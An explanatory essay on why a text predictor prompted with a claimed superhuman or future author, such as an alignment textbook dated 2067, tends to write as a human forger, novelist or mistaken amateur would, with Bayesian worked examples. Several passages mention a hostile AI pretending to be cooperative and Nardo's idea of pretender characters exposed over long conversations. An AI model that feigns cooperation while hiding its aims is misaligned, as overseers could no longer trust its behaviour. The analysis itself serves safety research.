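# Why a text predictor may treat a claimed superhuman author as fiction, forgery or error

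## What a prompt tells a text predictor about its author

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it can write a continuation with the style and knowledge that the opening suggests, such as more legal prose after the first clause of a contract or more uncertain spelling after the start of a child's letter. Around 2022, several researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, thought this might be a way to get knowledge that no human yet has. Their idea was to give a strong enough model the first page of a book attributed to a wiser author, or to one from a later century, and let it write the rest. Whether that could work depends on what the model infers from the first page, above all how much probability it gives to the page's claim about who wrote it.

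### Predicting text means guessing at its author

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

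The model's probabilities come from training on a corpus, a body of text that for large models runs to trillions of tokens. At each position in each document, the training procedure computes a penalty, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to make that penalty slightly smaller. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose an opening leads to the word "beer" 70% of the time and to "tea" the other 30%. A model that gives exactly those odds has an average penalty of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives "beer" 99% and "tea" 1% averages 1.39, because its penalty is so large whenever "tea" comes next. Training therefore pushes a model towards being calibrated, which means that things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

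*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, calls this phase pre-training and calls a model that has gone through only this phase a base model. The assistants that the public uses have had further training. The 2022 proposal had in mind something close to an ideal base model, a predictor that outputs its best estimate of what text comes next and has no other aim.

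Predicting the next word accurately takes more than grammar. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a document whose hidden context is friends in a bar, which shifts the next-word probabilities towards "beer" and "wine". The text need not mention the bar. A model that can infer the setting from other signs will predict more accurately than one that cannot, and the same holds for who the author is, when the text was written and what it is for.

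Andreas demonstrated this inference with a toy case, an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, A; some believe a different set, B; and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and no article names its author's type. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Most of the network's own articles were consistent with believing only one set, 31% with A and 33% with B. The remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed both. A simple linear model could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. The network had learned to represent the author's type without being trained to identify it, because the type determines which propositions can come next.

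Andreas asks what should follow a sentence that starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A good prediction depends on what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe, and facts about root vegetables are little help.

The toy encyclopedia is very different from the internet, and Andreas concedes that the models of 2022 inferred their authors much less cleanly. He also describes an experiment with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was positive or negative.

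Much stronger models can sometimes name the person who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. These models were assistants answering a direct question, and a base model predicting a sentence may use less of what it has learned. Recognition also depended on familiarity with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors unknown to it.

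Any model can recover only so much about an author from a prompt. According to *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), systems that learn from text without the situation in which people produced it acquire a provably impoverished picture of what those people meant. A predictor is usually left with several candidate authors, and it averages the next-token probabilities for each, giving more weight to the likelier authors.

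### A claim on the page is only an observation

Conditioning a probability distribution on some information means discarding every case that does not fit it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A prompt, the text that a user supplies for the model to continue, conditions a text predictor in this way. It leaves only the documents that begin with the prompt, out of all those that could have appeared in the corpus.

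*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains the limits of a prompt by comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, some of which end up online and then in a training set. The paper takes an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there. A user can ask the predictor to assume that the camera shows a diamond, but can get it to assume that the diamond is in the vault only by finding footage that would be very unlikely if the diamond were gone. The paper calls an assumption about what the camera shows an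 observation conditional.

A café with a sign in the window reading "World's best coffee" presents the same situation. Someone who sees the sign should expect coffee typical of places that put up such signs. Their expectation would be very different if they knew that the café served the world's best coffee, but a larger sign would not give them that knowledge.

What a predictor infers from an observation also depends on what it already knows. Hubinger and colleagues use Hubinger himself as an example. If a prompt says he is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family. A model that knows much more, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might instead infer that there was an earthquake. Extra knowledge often gives a predictor reasons to doubt what the prompt suggests on its surface.

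A date is likewise one clue among others. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents with years in them, changed every year to 2026, and asked again whether a human or an AI had written each one. Three of the strongest models changed at most four verdicts each on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the researchers repeated the question without changing the dates, so the content outweighed the date. Dates could still mislead a model. On texts in which an AI had written up a human's ideas, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80.3% of the time, but only 35.4% of the time when it argued from a date in the text that it must predate language models.

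### What a predictor can work out and what it displays

A predictor's output is a guess about what somebody else wrote, so its quality need not match the quality of what the predictor could work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) describes a hypothetical web page that lists numbers in threes, with the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The page's author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which for large enough numbers is beyond any known practical method. Training a model to predict text by ordinary people can therefore reward abilities that those people lack.

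A predictor can be more capable than the author whose text it continues. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man well enough to foresee his errors and plays him on stage, errors included. Her performance is no evidence that she would make those errors herself. Likewise, a predictor that could prove a hard theorem should still continue a failing student's half-finished homework with more failing homework. Training penalized it for every departure from what the student actually wrote, and a correct proof would be a departure. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if nobody today could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, asking a model to predict present-day text will not elicit that ability, even if the model has it.

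People disagree about how much hidden ability real models have. Jan Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky, objected that we can infer very little about what a system with limited resources will learn from what a training penalty would reward in the limit, and that predicting each of a person's random slips would usually be a waste of effort. Paul Christiano accepted most of Yudkowsky's post but asked whether a model gets its useful abilities *in order to* predict humans or *by* predicting them. He proposed comparing a model that forecasts the outcome of a news story directly with the same model predicting a human who reasons about the story step by step. To the extent that the second method does better, the model's skill comes from reproducing human reasoning, and it has less hidden ability than the actress analogy suggests. Christiano expected this to remain an empirical question until long after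 AI had transformed society.

A commenter called titotal raised the same worry about chess, arguing that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess, and that a program built to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that records often state the result before the moves, so a good enough predictor might play at a superhuman level if the prompt began by announcing that White wins. Titotal replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games. The 2022 proposals rely on a larger version of Shlomi's trick, and titotal's reply only touched on its weakness, which is that the most likely game under such a heading is one between two humans in which Black blundered.

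It is unclear how much this matters now that developers train models on much besides human text. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained purely on prediction had become an academic question. Marks and colleagues give some reason to think otherwise. In their account, an assistant remains largely a predictor, and its later training mostly determines which character it predicts, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

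### The textbook from the future

Safety researchers most wanted a predictor's help with alignment, the problem of building capable AI systems that reliably pursue what people intend them to. In an online exchange about GPT-6, then a name for an imagined model far beyond any in existence, a participant who doubted that such a model would cause disaster suggested giving it the line "Advanced AI Alignment, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, release date: March 2067, Chapter 1:". The model would then print its estimate of a future textbook, and a small team in a closed room could check the result before anyone relied on it. The idea is appealing because reading a book seems much safer than switching on a superhuman agent, and checking a proposed solution is usually easier than finding one.

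Another participant in the exchange was less sure what the line would produce. They thought it might be an article about Yudkowsky's book, a joke book written today, or the real book with the subtle errors Yudkowsky might make. They had tried something similar on GPT-J, a small model by later standards, and got an index with some chapter names.

Adam Jermyn worked out the proposal in more detail in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), in response to a question from Hubinger. His prompt describes a textbook from an invented history. In 2000, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning, puts chips with more than 10,000 transistors under the same sort of control as dangerous drugs, and begins to spend 2% of its income on alignment. This continues for two thousand years. In 4000, researchers announce a solution and publish a textbook with proofs, which people spend another century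 checking by machine and by hand. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:".

Jermyn's imagined model receives observations about the world and the beginning of a text, and he assumes that it stays a good model of the world whatever the observations are. He says his argument depends heavily on this assumption. An ordinary language model has no separate input for observations, so the two-thousand-year history would reach it as a few paragraphs at the top of a document. Those paragraphs are good evidence that somebody wrote about a two-thousand-year ban, but not necessarily that the ban happened.

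Jermyn saw part of the difficulty in a simpler prompt, in which a speaker called Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and answers questions. The model might be predicting an Alice who is what she says she is. It might be predicting a hostile AI that is playing along, which worried Jermyn most. Or it might be predicting "Confused Alice", an overconfident human who sincerely believes her own claim.

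In July 2022 Arun Jose took up a similar plan, which he credits to the pseudonymous writer Janus, to have a model simulate a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) describes prompting as naming a property of the world, after which the model picks among the worlds that have it according to how likely they are. A commenter replied that this confuses fixing a feature of the model's internal picture of the world with feeding it a sentence such as "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher". Jose answered that he had meant prompting, and that in a powerful enough model he expected prompts that seem alike to pick out similar worlds.

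Jose saw it as an advantage that these models rank outcomes by likelihood rather than by quality. In his example, a model asked for a great many paperclips writes a story in which somebody buys them at a shop, whereas a system built to maximise paperclips might do something drastic. A model asked for the world's best alignment research also ranks the possible outcomes by likelihood.

Nearly every document that opens with a textbook title page dated 2067, or with a speaker who claims superhuman abilities, was written by a present-day human who is making it up or is mistaken. So a calibrated predictor will continue as that human would, even if it could work out a better answer.

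## How the inference to a human imitator works

Two rules of probability connect the usual origin of documents that claim a superhuman author to what a predictor will write. They show how much evidence a prompt would need before the predictor wrote as the claimed author would, and why a grander claim often provides less evidence.

### A weighted average over possible authors

Let c stand for the text of the prompt, including its claim about who wrote it, and let x stand for a possible continuation. If a ranges over the authors who could have produced c, the predictor's weighted average is

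p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

Each term multiplies the probability that author a wrote the prompt by the probability that a would continue it with x. Suppose there are only two candidates, a genuine superhuman author and a human imitator. The genuine author would open a chapter with the word "Lemma" 30% of the time, and the imitator would do so 2% of the time. If the predictor assigns the genuine author a probability of 0.001, it gives "Lemma" a probability of 2.03%, which is close to the imitator's 2%.

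Although software draws one token at a time from these averages, each text sampled from an ideal predictor follows one author's habits throughout, because the predictor reweighs the authors after each token. Sampling this way gives the same distribution of texts as picking one author at random with probabilities p(a | c) and letting that author write everything. One sample in a thousand follows the genuine author, and the other 999 follow the imitator.

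Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, describes the same structure in terms borrowed from quantum physics. In this account, a language model simulates at once every text-generating process that fits the prompt, and further text changes the weight on each process in a roughly Bayesian way. Nardo concludes that prompts work by ruling processes out, so a user who wants good answers has to write something that no process giving bad answers would plausibly have produced.

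The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(a | c) = p(a) · p(c | a) / p(c)

Here p(a) is the prior, the probability of author a before the predictor sees the prompt c, and p(c | a) is the fraction of that author's texts that begin with c. With two candidates, odds are easier to work with. The odds on the genuine author after the prompt equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio p(c | genuine) / p(c | imitator).

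### A worked example

In an invented example, a corpus has 10 billion documents, 20 of them written by superhuman authors. Ten of those 20 open with a heading such as "A full solution, by a superhuman author". Only about one human document in a million has such a heading, but that still comes to 9,990 documents.

The heading is strong evidence. It is about 500,000 times as common among superhuman authors as among humans, so it raises the probability of a superhuman author from 2 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. Because the prior was so low, there are still 999 human imitators for every genuine superhuman author.

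About 1 sample in 1,000 then follows the genuine author. A user could draw 1,000 samples, with a 63% chance that at least one is genuine, and search them for it. This might work where answers are quick and easy to check. It would be hopeless if the share were one in a billion, and even one in a thousand is generous, since a corpus of human writing contains no superhuman documents. Hubinger and colleagues argue, however, that a good predictor always assigns some probability to its corpus having included work by a superintelligent AI, even if it included none.

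If a genuine author starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the prompt must contain further text that a genuine author would be 999 times as likely to write as an imitator before the two become equally likely. That likelihood ratio is just under 10 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Reaching 90% takes about 13 bits, and reaching 99% takes nearly 17. Each thousandfold cut in the starting probability adds about 10 more.

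Ten bits is very little text, but it can take much more text to provide ten bits of evidence for a genuine author, because an imitator can copy most of what that author would write. For example, a sentence assuring the reader that the book is real adds almost no evidence, because a forger would include it as readily as an honest publisher.

### How each generated word shifts the odds

The predictor updates its odds on the possible authors after each token, so the odds on the imitator after k tokens are the starting odds multiplied by k likelihood ratios, one for each token. Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 and each token of a typical imitator's text multiplies them by 1.01 on average. After 100 tokens they are 2.7 times as high. After 700 tokens, roughly a page of print, they are a little over a thousand times as high, or about a million to 1.

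A single detail can be strong evidence of when a text was written. *Wikipedia articles from the future*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, collects invented encyclopedia entries, one of which looks back on a "quantum computing winter" that ended in 2031. Every scientist the entry names was already well known when it was written. It credits one of them, Alexei Kitaev, who was born in 1963, with a new proof in 2061. A well-informed predictor would be nearly sure from that sentence alone that the author lived in the early twenty-first century.

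The reweighing does not change the average share of genuine samples, which stays at one in a thousand. In the rare sample that opens as the genuine author would, the words raise the odds of the genuine author. As a sample gets longer, it becomes clear which author it has, often within the first page. After a page in an imitator's style, the odds against chapter two being better are about a million to one.

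Nardo conjectures a more lopsided effect in conversations with chatbots. A character who only pretends to be obedient can do everything an obedient character does, but an obedient character would never do what gives the pretender away. So a long enough conversation should eventually expose a pretender but can never prove that a character is sincere. This cannot be quite right for an ideal predictor's own samples, because they can't reveal pretenders more often than the starting weights allow. (Real chats may behave differently, because the user's half is not sampled from the predictor.) The asymmetry also fails for a superhuman author, who can produce the solution when a human imitator cannot. But a textbook usually puts its solution after a preface and an introduction that a competent imitator could also have written, so the predictor has probably settled on the imitator by the point where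 the solution should appear.

### Why a stronger claim can be less credible

Large claims are as easy to write as small ones, but they are true of fewer people. Nardo illustrates this with two characters. The first, Alice, is a smart, honest assistant sitting in the Bodleian Library in Oxford on 1 March 2023 with access to an online encyclopedia. A character called Bob asks her a question. Characters like Alice tend to answer correctly in internet text, so a prompt that describes this scene usually works better than the question alone.

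The second character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. According to Nardo, flattery improves the answers only if characters flattered that way on the actual internet are more likely to be right, and characters like Jane appear only in fiction. On the usual IQ scale, the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of it. A score of 200 would be too rare to expect even once among everyone alive, and 9000 is meaningless. The model can therefore assign a higher probability to Jane being fictional than to Alice being fictional. The geniuses of bad films and novels speak a dozen languages, beat grandmasters at chess and make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it. Nardo expects Jane to invent more gadgets than Alice but give fewer correct blueprints, although the post reports no test of this.

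Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that 80% of the characters introduced in texts as good physics teachers really know physics. Those who know it answer a certain question correctly 95% of the time, and the rest do so 40% of the time. A prompt that introduces such a teacher would then produce the right answer 84% of the time. A character who really had an IQ of 9000 would always answer correctly. But if only one in 10,000 characters described that way is genuine, and the rest are right 40% of the time, a prompt that introduces one would produce the right answer only about 40% of the time.

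Genuine experts also rarely make such grand claims. A leading mathematician heads a paper with its title and the name of a university, without claiming to be the smartest person alive. This lowers p(c | genuine) in the odds formula. If it falls below p(c | imitator), the claim makes a genuine author less likely, and the prompt would be better without it.

A user might try to vouch for Jane by starting the prompt with a line saying that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". Nardo explains why this fails with an idea from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Readers treat a book's blurb or preface as a reliable description that stands outside the story. Derrida denied that any text has this standing, and a prompt's first line certainly lacks it. The model has to weigh that line together with the rest of the prompt, and a description as absurd as Jane's discredits it. *thoughts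 on the waluigi effect*, a later response to Nardo, is more cautious and calls it unclear whether a language model can treat the contents of a prompt as ground truth.

### Four kinds of claim

How low the prior is depends on what the prompt claims. A lost work by a known genius is the easiest to believe, because such works do turn up. In 1976 the mathematician George Andrews found a bundle of pages from the end of Srinivasa Ramanujan's life in a Cambridge library, and other mathematicians spent decades proving the formulas in it. There are also forgeries, such as the Shakespeare play that William Henry Ireland passed off on a London theatre in 1796. A predictor trained on accounts of both can estimate how often such claims are true and compare the style with the author's surviving writing. However, a lost work contains only what its author could have written. A lost Ramanujan notebook would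 be valuable, but it would not answer questions that nobody had asked by his death in 1920.

In 1913 Ramanujan, then an unknown genius working as a clerk in Madras, sent formulas without proofs to several Cambridge mathematicians. G. H. Hardy took the letter seriously because he thought nobody could have made up some of the formulas if they were false. What Ramanujan wrote about himself could equally have come from a crank, but the formulas were far more likely to come from a genius than from a crank. The prior for a claim to be an unknown genius is low but not negligible, because such people exist but far more people wrongly believe they are one. The predictor also has no earlier work by the person to compare with the new text.

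A training corpus that closed in 2026 contains no genuine documents from 2067, so any document in it with that date is a story, a forecast, a joke or a typing error. A strict count would put the prior probability that such a date is genuine at zero, but a predictor's estimate might be higher. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a corpus mixes texts from many years, so a model need not assign zero probability to one from a later year. The model's estimate of when collection stopped may also be uncertain, and developers sometimes train a model on one year's text and then continue with the next year's. A date a few months past the cutoff is therefore quite believable, but one forty years past it is much less so. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model might rate it more likely that somebody somehow produced the remarkable document today than that a page from the future had entered its corpus.

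The prior probability that an advanced AI wrote a given text is rising. Until recently, humans wrote nearly every text in the voice of a brilliant machine, usually as science fiction. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990, most likely played by exceptional humans, with one from 2022, almost certainly played by a program. The same shift may happen with prose as capable systems write more of it.

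### Two early exchanges

In July 2022 a researcher proposed using a large language model as an assistant for alignment research. The researcher conceded that a date in a prompt does not show whether a text was written in 2030 or by somebody today pretending that it is 2030. One commenter was confident that the same forum would contain an essay posing as a blog post from five years ahead. The commenter searched for one, and the first result was *Wikipedia articles from the future*.

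That thread shows how easily people can make such texts. Its founder recommended the fake encyclopedia entry because it takes less work than an argument or a story. One contributor wrote an account of how marriage between more than two people became legal by copying Wikipedia's article on same-sex marriage in the United States with minor edits, on the theory that the legal changes might follow fifty years later. Another recalled that in 2008 the German computer magazine *c't* had asked its readers for covers from 2033 and received more than 100.

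The commenter then asked why anyone would expect a prompt for an alignment textbook from a hundred years in the future to produce text far outside the training data, when the most likely continuation resembles the writing already in that data by people pretending to be from the future. Minerva, a Google model that had recently done surprisingly well at mathematics, had made the commenter a little less pessimistic. But Minerva had learned from text with many examples of the right kind of reasoning and few of the wrong kind, and nobody had a comparable set of examples of people completely solving problems like alignment. The researcher agreed that prompting alone would probably not produce the textbook, but thought a very powerful model might still do so if it could take in observations about the world and actually treated them as true. This is close to what Jermyn had assumed.

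Another exchange concerned a prompt that would tell a base model to do what a named person would have wanted after careful thought. One participant objected that the model would write whatever text tends to follow such a prompt on the internet. For example, the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory" is followed on today's internet by fiction about an imaginary factory, so a highly capable model should write fiction. The opponent replied that a language model absorbs the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors, and that a better one would absorb more. The objector agreed, because a model with more knowledge is more likely to identify the heading as part of a story.

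The objector said that a model trained on the internet can still be trusted on some subjects, even though some of the internet's content is false, because the rate of fabrication varies by subject and a good model learns the rates. Proofs that there are infinitely many primes are standard material and people rarely fake them, so a model's proof will usually be sound. Blueprints for a working fusion power plant are all fictional or wrong, because nobody knows how to build one. If a model responded to a heading for such blueprints with a working design, the objector argued, that would be a mistake in next-word prediction. Another participant added that people do fabricate the kind of text one would want from a superhuman AI.

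A more capable predictor improves on both factors in the weighted average. Its p(x | genuine, c) may come closer to what a superhuman author would write, so the rare genuine sample gets better. Its p(genuine | c) also gets closer to the true base rate, so the genuine sample stays rare. A weaker predictor might mistake the fiction for genuine text, but its imitation of a superhuman author would be worse.

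### What the argument assumes

One premise is that the predictor is calibrated about claims of authorship. Training pushes only weakly toward this calibration when a heading is rare. In the invented corpus above, about 10,000 documents in 10 billion carry the superhuman heading, so a model that took every one of them at face value would predict worse on only one document in a million. Such a model would write its best guess at the superhuman text far more often than one time in a thousand. But a large model has probably learned how people use false attributions in general, and could apply that to a rare heading. A user who relies on the model believing the heading is relying on an error that better training tends to remove. Even if the error remains, the predictor must still be able to work out what a superhuman author would write, with no examples to learn from.

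The argument also assumes that humans wrote the corpus. If the corpus includes genuine superhuman documents, the prior probability of a superhuman author rises, and at some point the claimed author becomes the most likely one. This has already happened in chess, where strong programs have left records of a great many games. There is no such precedent for a textbook that solves alignment. Text by AI systems of ordinary ability would not make the claimed author more likely, since it adds another kind of imitator.

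The last premise is that the model only predicts text. If developers then reward it for correct answers, its outputs no longer have to match the frequencies in any corpus, and a false heading does not have to lead to a false solution. How much this weakens the conclusion depends on how much of the predictor survives this training. Marks and colleagues think that a good deal of it does.

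## What the predictor writes under each explanation

A human imitator may be a novelist, a hoaxer or an amateur who believes the claim, and each would continue the same opening differently. For example, a text might open with "A Proof of Goldbach's Conjecture. Received by the editors 3 May 2100." The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7, and nobody has proved it. A genuine paper from 2100 would go on to prove it. A predictor's continuation depends on how it explains the presence of such a line in a corpus that closed decades earlier.

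### Fiction and parody

Climate and population forecasts often run to 2100, but hardly anyone except a fiction writer dates a document to that year. If a model treats a document with a 2030 heading as written in the present, Hubinger and colleagues expect that it will very likely predict fiction.

If the predictor treats the text as fiction, it may continue as a novelist would. An elderly mathematician might open the paper at breakfast, telephone her rival and burst into tears. The story would give only a few details of the proof, perhaps that it runs to 300 pages or relies on a symmetry everyone had overlooked. Readers only have to accept that the proof exists, and most would stop reading if the novelist managed to write it out in full. Such a text is easy to recognise because it describes the proof's beauty and consequences without giving any steps that can be checked.

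Parody is harder to spot on the first page, because it keeps the layout of the real thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". The title would suit either an April Fools' Day joke on LessWrong or a serious attempt to get a textbook out of a model. A parody of the Goldbach paper might have an abstract and six numbered lemmas before the author says the margin is too small for the seventh. A user who read only the first few hundred words of the sample might think the prompt had worked.

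Some authors also give a modest article a grand title. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. The equivalent under the Goldbach heading would be a short, accurate history of the problem without a proof.

### Forgery

A forger wants readers to believe the attribution, so they are careful with whatever readers are likely to check. Details in the prompt that a joke wouldn't need, such as an editor's name, subject codes and a serious list of references, make forgery more likely. A date of 2100 makes it less likely, because a forger would choose a more believable story, such as a notebook found in a dead professor's attic.

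In the 1860s Denis Vrain-Lucas sold the French geometer Michel Chasles thousands of forged letters, including some in which Blaise Pascal set out the law of gravity before Isaac Newton. Critics found that Vrain-Lucas had taken the planetary figures from a late edition of Newton's *Principia*, since he could give Pascal only the physics he could find in a book.

A forged Goldbach paper would probably open with correct, standard facts about primes, followed by a dense central section. The decisive step might rest on a theorem from 2091 that no reader can look up. A good sign of forgery is that the claims a reader can check are already known and the new ones can't be checked. A predictor that knew more mathematics than the forger would still leave this gap, because it would be predicting what the forger would write. Of all the false continuations, this one would probably take up the most of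 an expert's time, because its author wrote it to survive inspection. Mathematics has an unusual defence in that readers can require a proof in a formal language, which a computer can verify line by line, but a textbook on alignment contains much less that can be verified.

### Sincere error

Without its date, the Goldbach line would most likely come from an amateur who believes the proof is correct. Mathematicians regularly receive such proofs of famous conjectures, and they are typically short, confident and elementary. The amateur might point out that primes are so common that an even number near a million is the sum of two primes in thousands of ways, and that the number of ways tends to grow for larger numbers. The amateur would then conclude that it can never fall to zero.

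The flaw is that a large average does not rule out one exceptional number. A reader can expose it by running the same argument on a case where the conclusion is false. Suppose a set of odd numbers is about as common as the primes, but every number in it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. No two of them can add up to a multiple of 3, so many even numbers are not the sum of two members. An argument that relies only on how common the primes are would also apply to this set and give the false conclusion that they are.

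An honest amateur would not normally date a paper 2100, so the date needs its own explanation. It could be a misprint for 2010, with two digits swapped. Hubinger and colleagues note that even the labels attached to a document may be fake or mistaken. If the date is a misprint, the text continues as a paper from 2010 would, and the reader can tell because the references stop in 2009. The title may also be wrong. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that *almost all* even numbers are sums of two primes. If the words "for almost all even numbers" had dropped out of the heading, a correct proof of that known result could follow.

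A few people sincerely claim impossible sources. In the 1890s a Geneva medium known as Hélène Smith spoke and wrote a language that she said came from Mars. The psychologist Théodore Flournoy showed that its grammar was essentially that of French, her own language. Someone who believed they were taking dictation from a mathematician from 2100 would presumably write down the mathematics they had learned at school.

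A false statement alone does not show whether a text is fiction or mistaken. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. The surrounding text usually helps show which. If the error is deliberate, somebody may correct the character or suffer for it, whereas a mistaken author goes on to rely on it.

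### A prompt, or the predictor's own words

People now write many openings only for a language model to continue, and a bare title with an impossible date looks like one of these. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a prompt describes something improbable enough, a model may assign a higher probability to somebody trying to extract a prediction than to the thing having happened. The corpus probably contains examples of prompts, which makes it easier for the model to infer that the text is one.

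The predictor might then write more of the user's prompt, for instance "Give every step in full and use only results known before 2025." Or it might continue a database of prompts, where the next entry could ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease dated 2095. Both are easy to recognise because the text makes requests and never answers them. This can also happen with ordinary requests. *llms roleplay characters*, a forum post about the characters that chatbots play, notes that the most plausible way to finish a user's request may be to make up new project requirements.

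It is hard to hide that a text is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number issued as a public challenge, whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. Anyone given the factors could check them with one multiplication, but a user who doesn't know them cannot put them into a prompt. Genuine documents from 2100 would be full of details that are similarly easy to check and impossible to invent. The user can leave such details out for the predictor to fill in, but a document that lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake also looks like a prompt.

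*llms roleplay characters* reports something similar in Google's Gemini assistants, which it describes as convinced that the year is 2024, that any evidence to the contrary is fake and that someone is testing them. One plausible guess in the post is that the assistants learned this from the many texts about people testing language models. Hubinger and colleagues consider the prompt problem minor for safety. A model that only lengthens its prompts is of little use, so companies have a commercial reason to train models to answer even when the models can tell that someone is prompting them.

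A predictor may also conclude that it wrote the text itself. After a page of generated text, it is mostly continuing its own work. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a predictor will find it easier to recognise its own writing than to produce writing that passes for somebody else's, just as it is easier to check a number's factors than to find them, though they allow that for some problems checking is harder.

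Let w be the weight that the predictor gives to being the author, h(x) the probability that some other author would continue with x, and p(x) its own probability of writing x. If its forecast of itself is accurate, then

p(x) = w · p(x) + (1 − w) · h(x)

For any w below 1, the only solution is p(x) = h(x), so a predictor with even a little doubt should write what other authors would. At w = 1, the equation reduces to p(x) = p(x), which any p satisfies. The Goldbach line could then lead to a proof, a recipe or one sentence repeated forever, and each would be a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to guarantee anything about such a model.

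A real model would not solve the equation exactly. It would have a rough estimate of its own habits, which would dominate its predictions as w approaches 1. If it estimates that it would write "Lemma" 50% of the time and other authors 2% of the time, and w is 0.9, it will write "Lemma" 45.2% of the time. A reader has little evidence for identifying this case, because the text may resemble any of the other continuations.

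### Details that conflict with reality

Suppose the line gave the date as 29 February 2100. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so that date will not exist. An editor working in 2100 would be very unlikely to make this mistake, but someone in the 2020s imagining 2100 could easily make it. A predictor that knows the rule would have good evidence that the scene is invented.

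Hubinger and colleagues say that a model might take a video with subtle violations of the laws of physics for a scene from an animated film. If the predictor similarly takes the Goldbach paper to be a prop in somebody's story, its mathematics needs to make no more sense than the equations on a blackboard in a film. The reader's best clue is the conflict, but the user who wrote the prompt probably did not notice it.

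A longer prompt has more chances to contradict the predictor's training data. If each invented detail has a 2% chance of doing so, a prompt with 50 such details has a 64% chance of at least one contradiction. Jermyn's history of the next two thousand years begins with a ban on machine-learning research in 2000, but any modern corpus contains such research from every year since.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second AI write the details so that they fit together. The predictor might then recognise the second AI's work and continue as that AI would. They also suggest using the second AI as a judge. The user would have the predictor assume that the judge has said a picture contains a dog, instead of showing it a particular picture of a dog. This leaves the predictor free to imagine a picture without contradictions. With the Goldbach paper, however, the predictor would write whatever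 is most likely to convince the judge, which might be a forgery.

### The AI assistant as an invented character

An invented speaker can still give useful answers, and AI assistants are the main example. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 got a base model to act as an assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an AI gave helpful replies, followed by a user's request. According to *llms roleplay characters*, the first proper chatbot's training data contained nothing about the character it was supposed to play. The robots in that data were fictional, could usually do more than reply to messages, and often spoke in a stiff, scientific way.

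The attribution to a helpful AI was therefore about as false as the date 2100. It worked because a well-informed human could have written the replies, and the corpus contained many human explanations. A predictor has no similar source for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, because no human has written one.

*You've never talked to a language model* (2023) describes a model that predicts both sides of a conversation, though the software lets it write only the AI's side. On this view, Bing Chat and ChatGPT are fictional characters that the model writes, and a user no more talks to the model than a reader of *Hamlet* talks to Shakespeare.

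In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers specified this character in far too little detail. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes the result as a job description without a biography. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist wrote that people chose some of the assistant's main traits early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, and that models filled in the rest. One commenter compared this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer may know the alien's planet and climate, but still has to make up its favourite video games.

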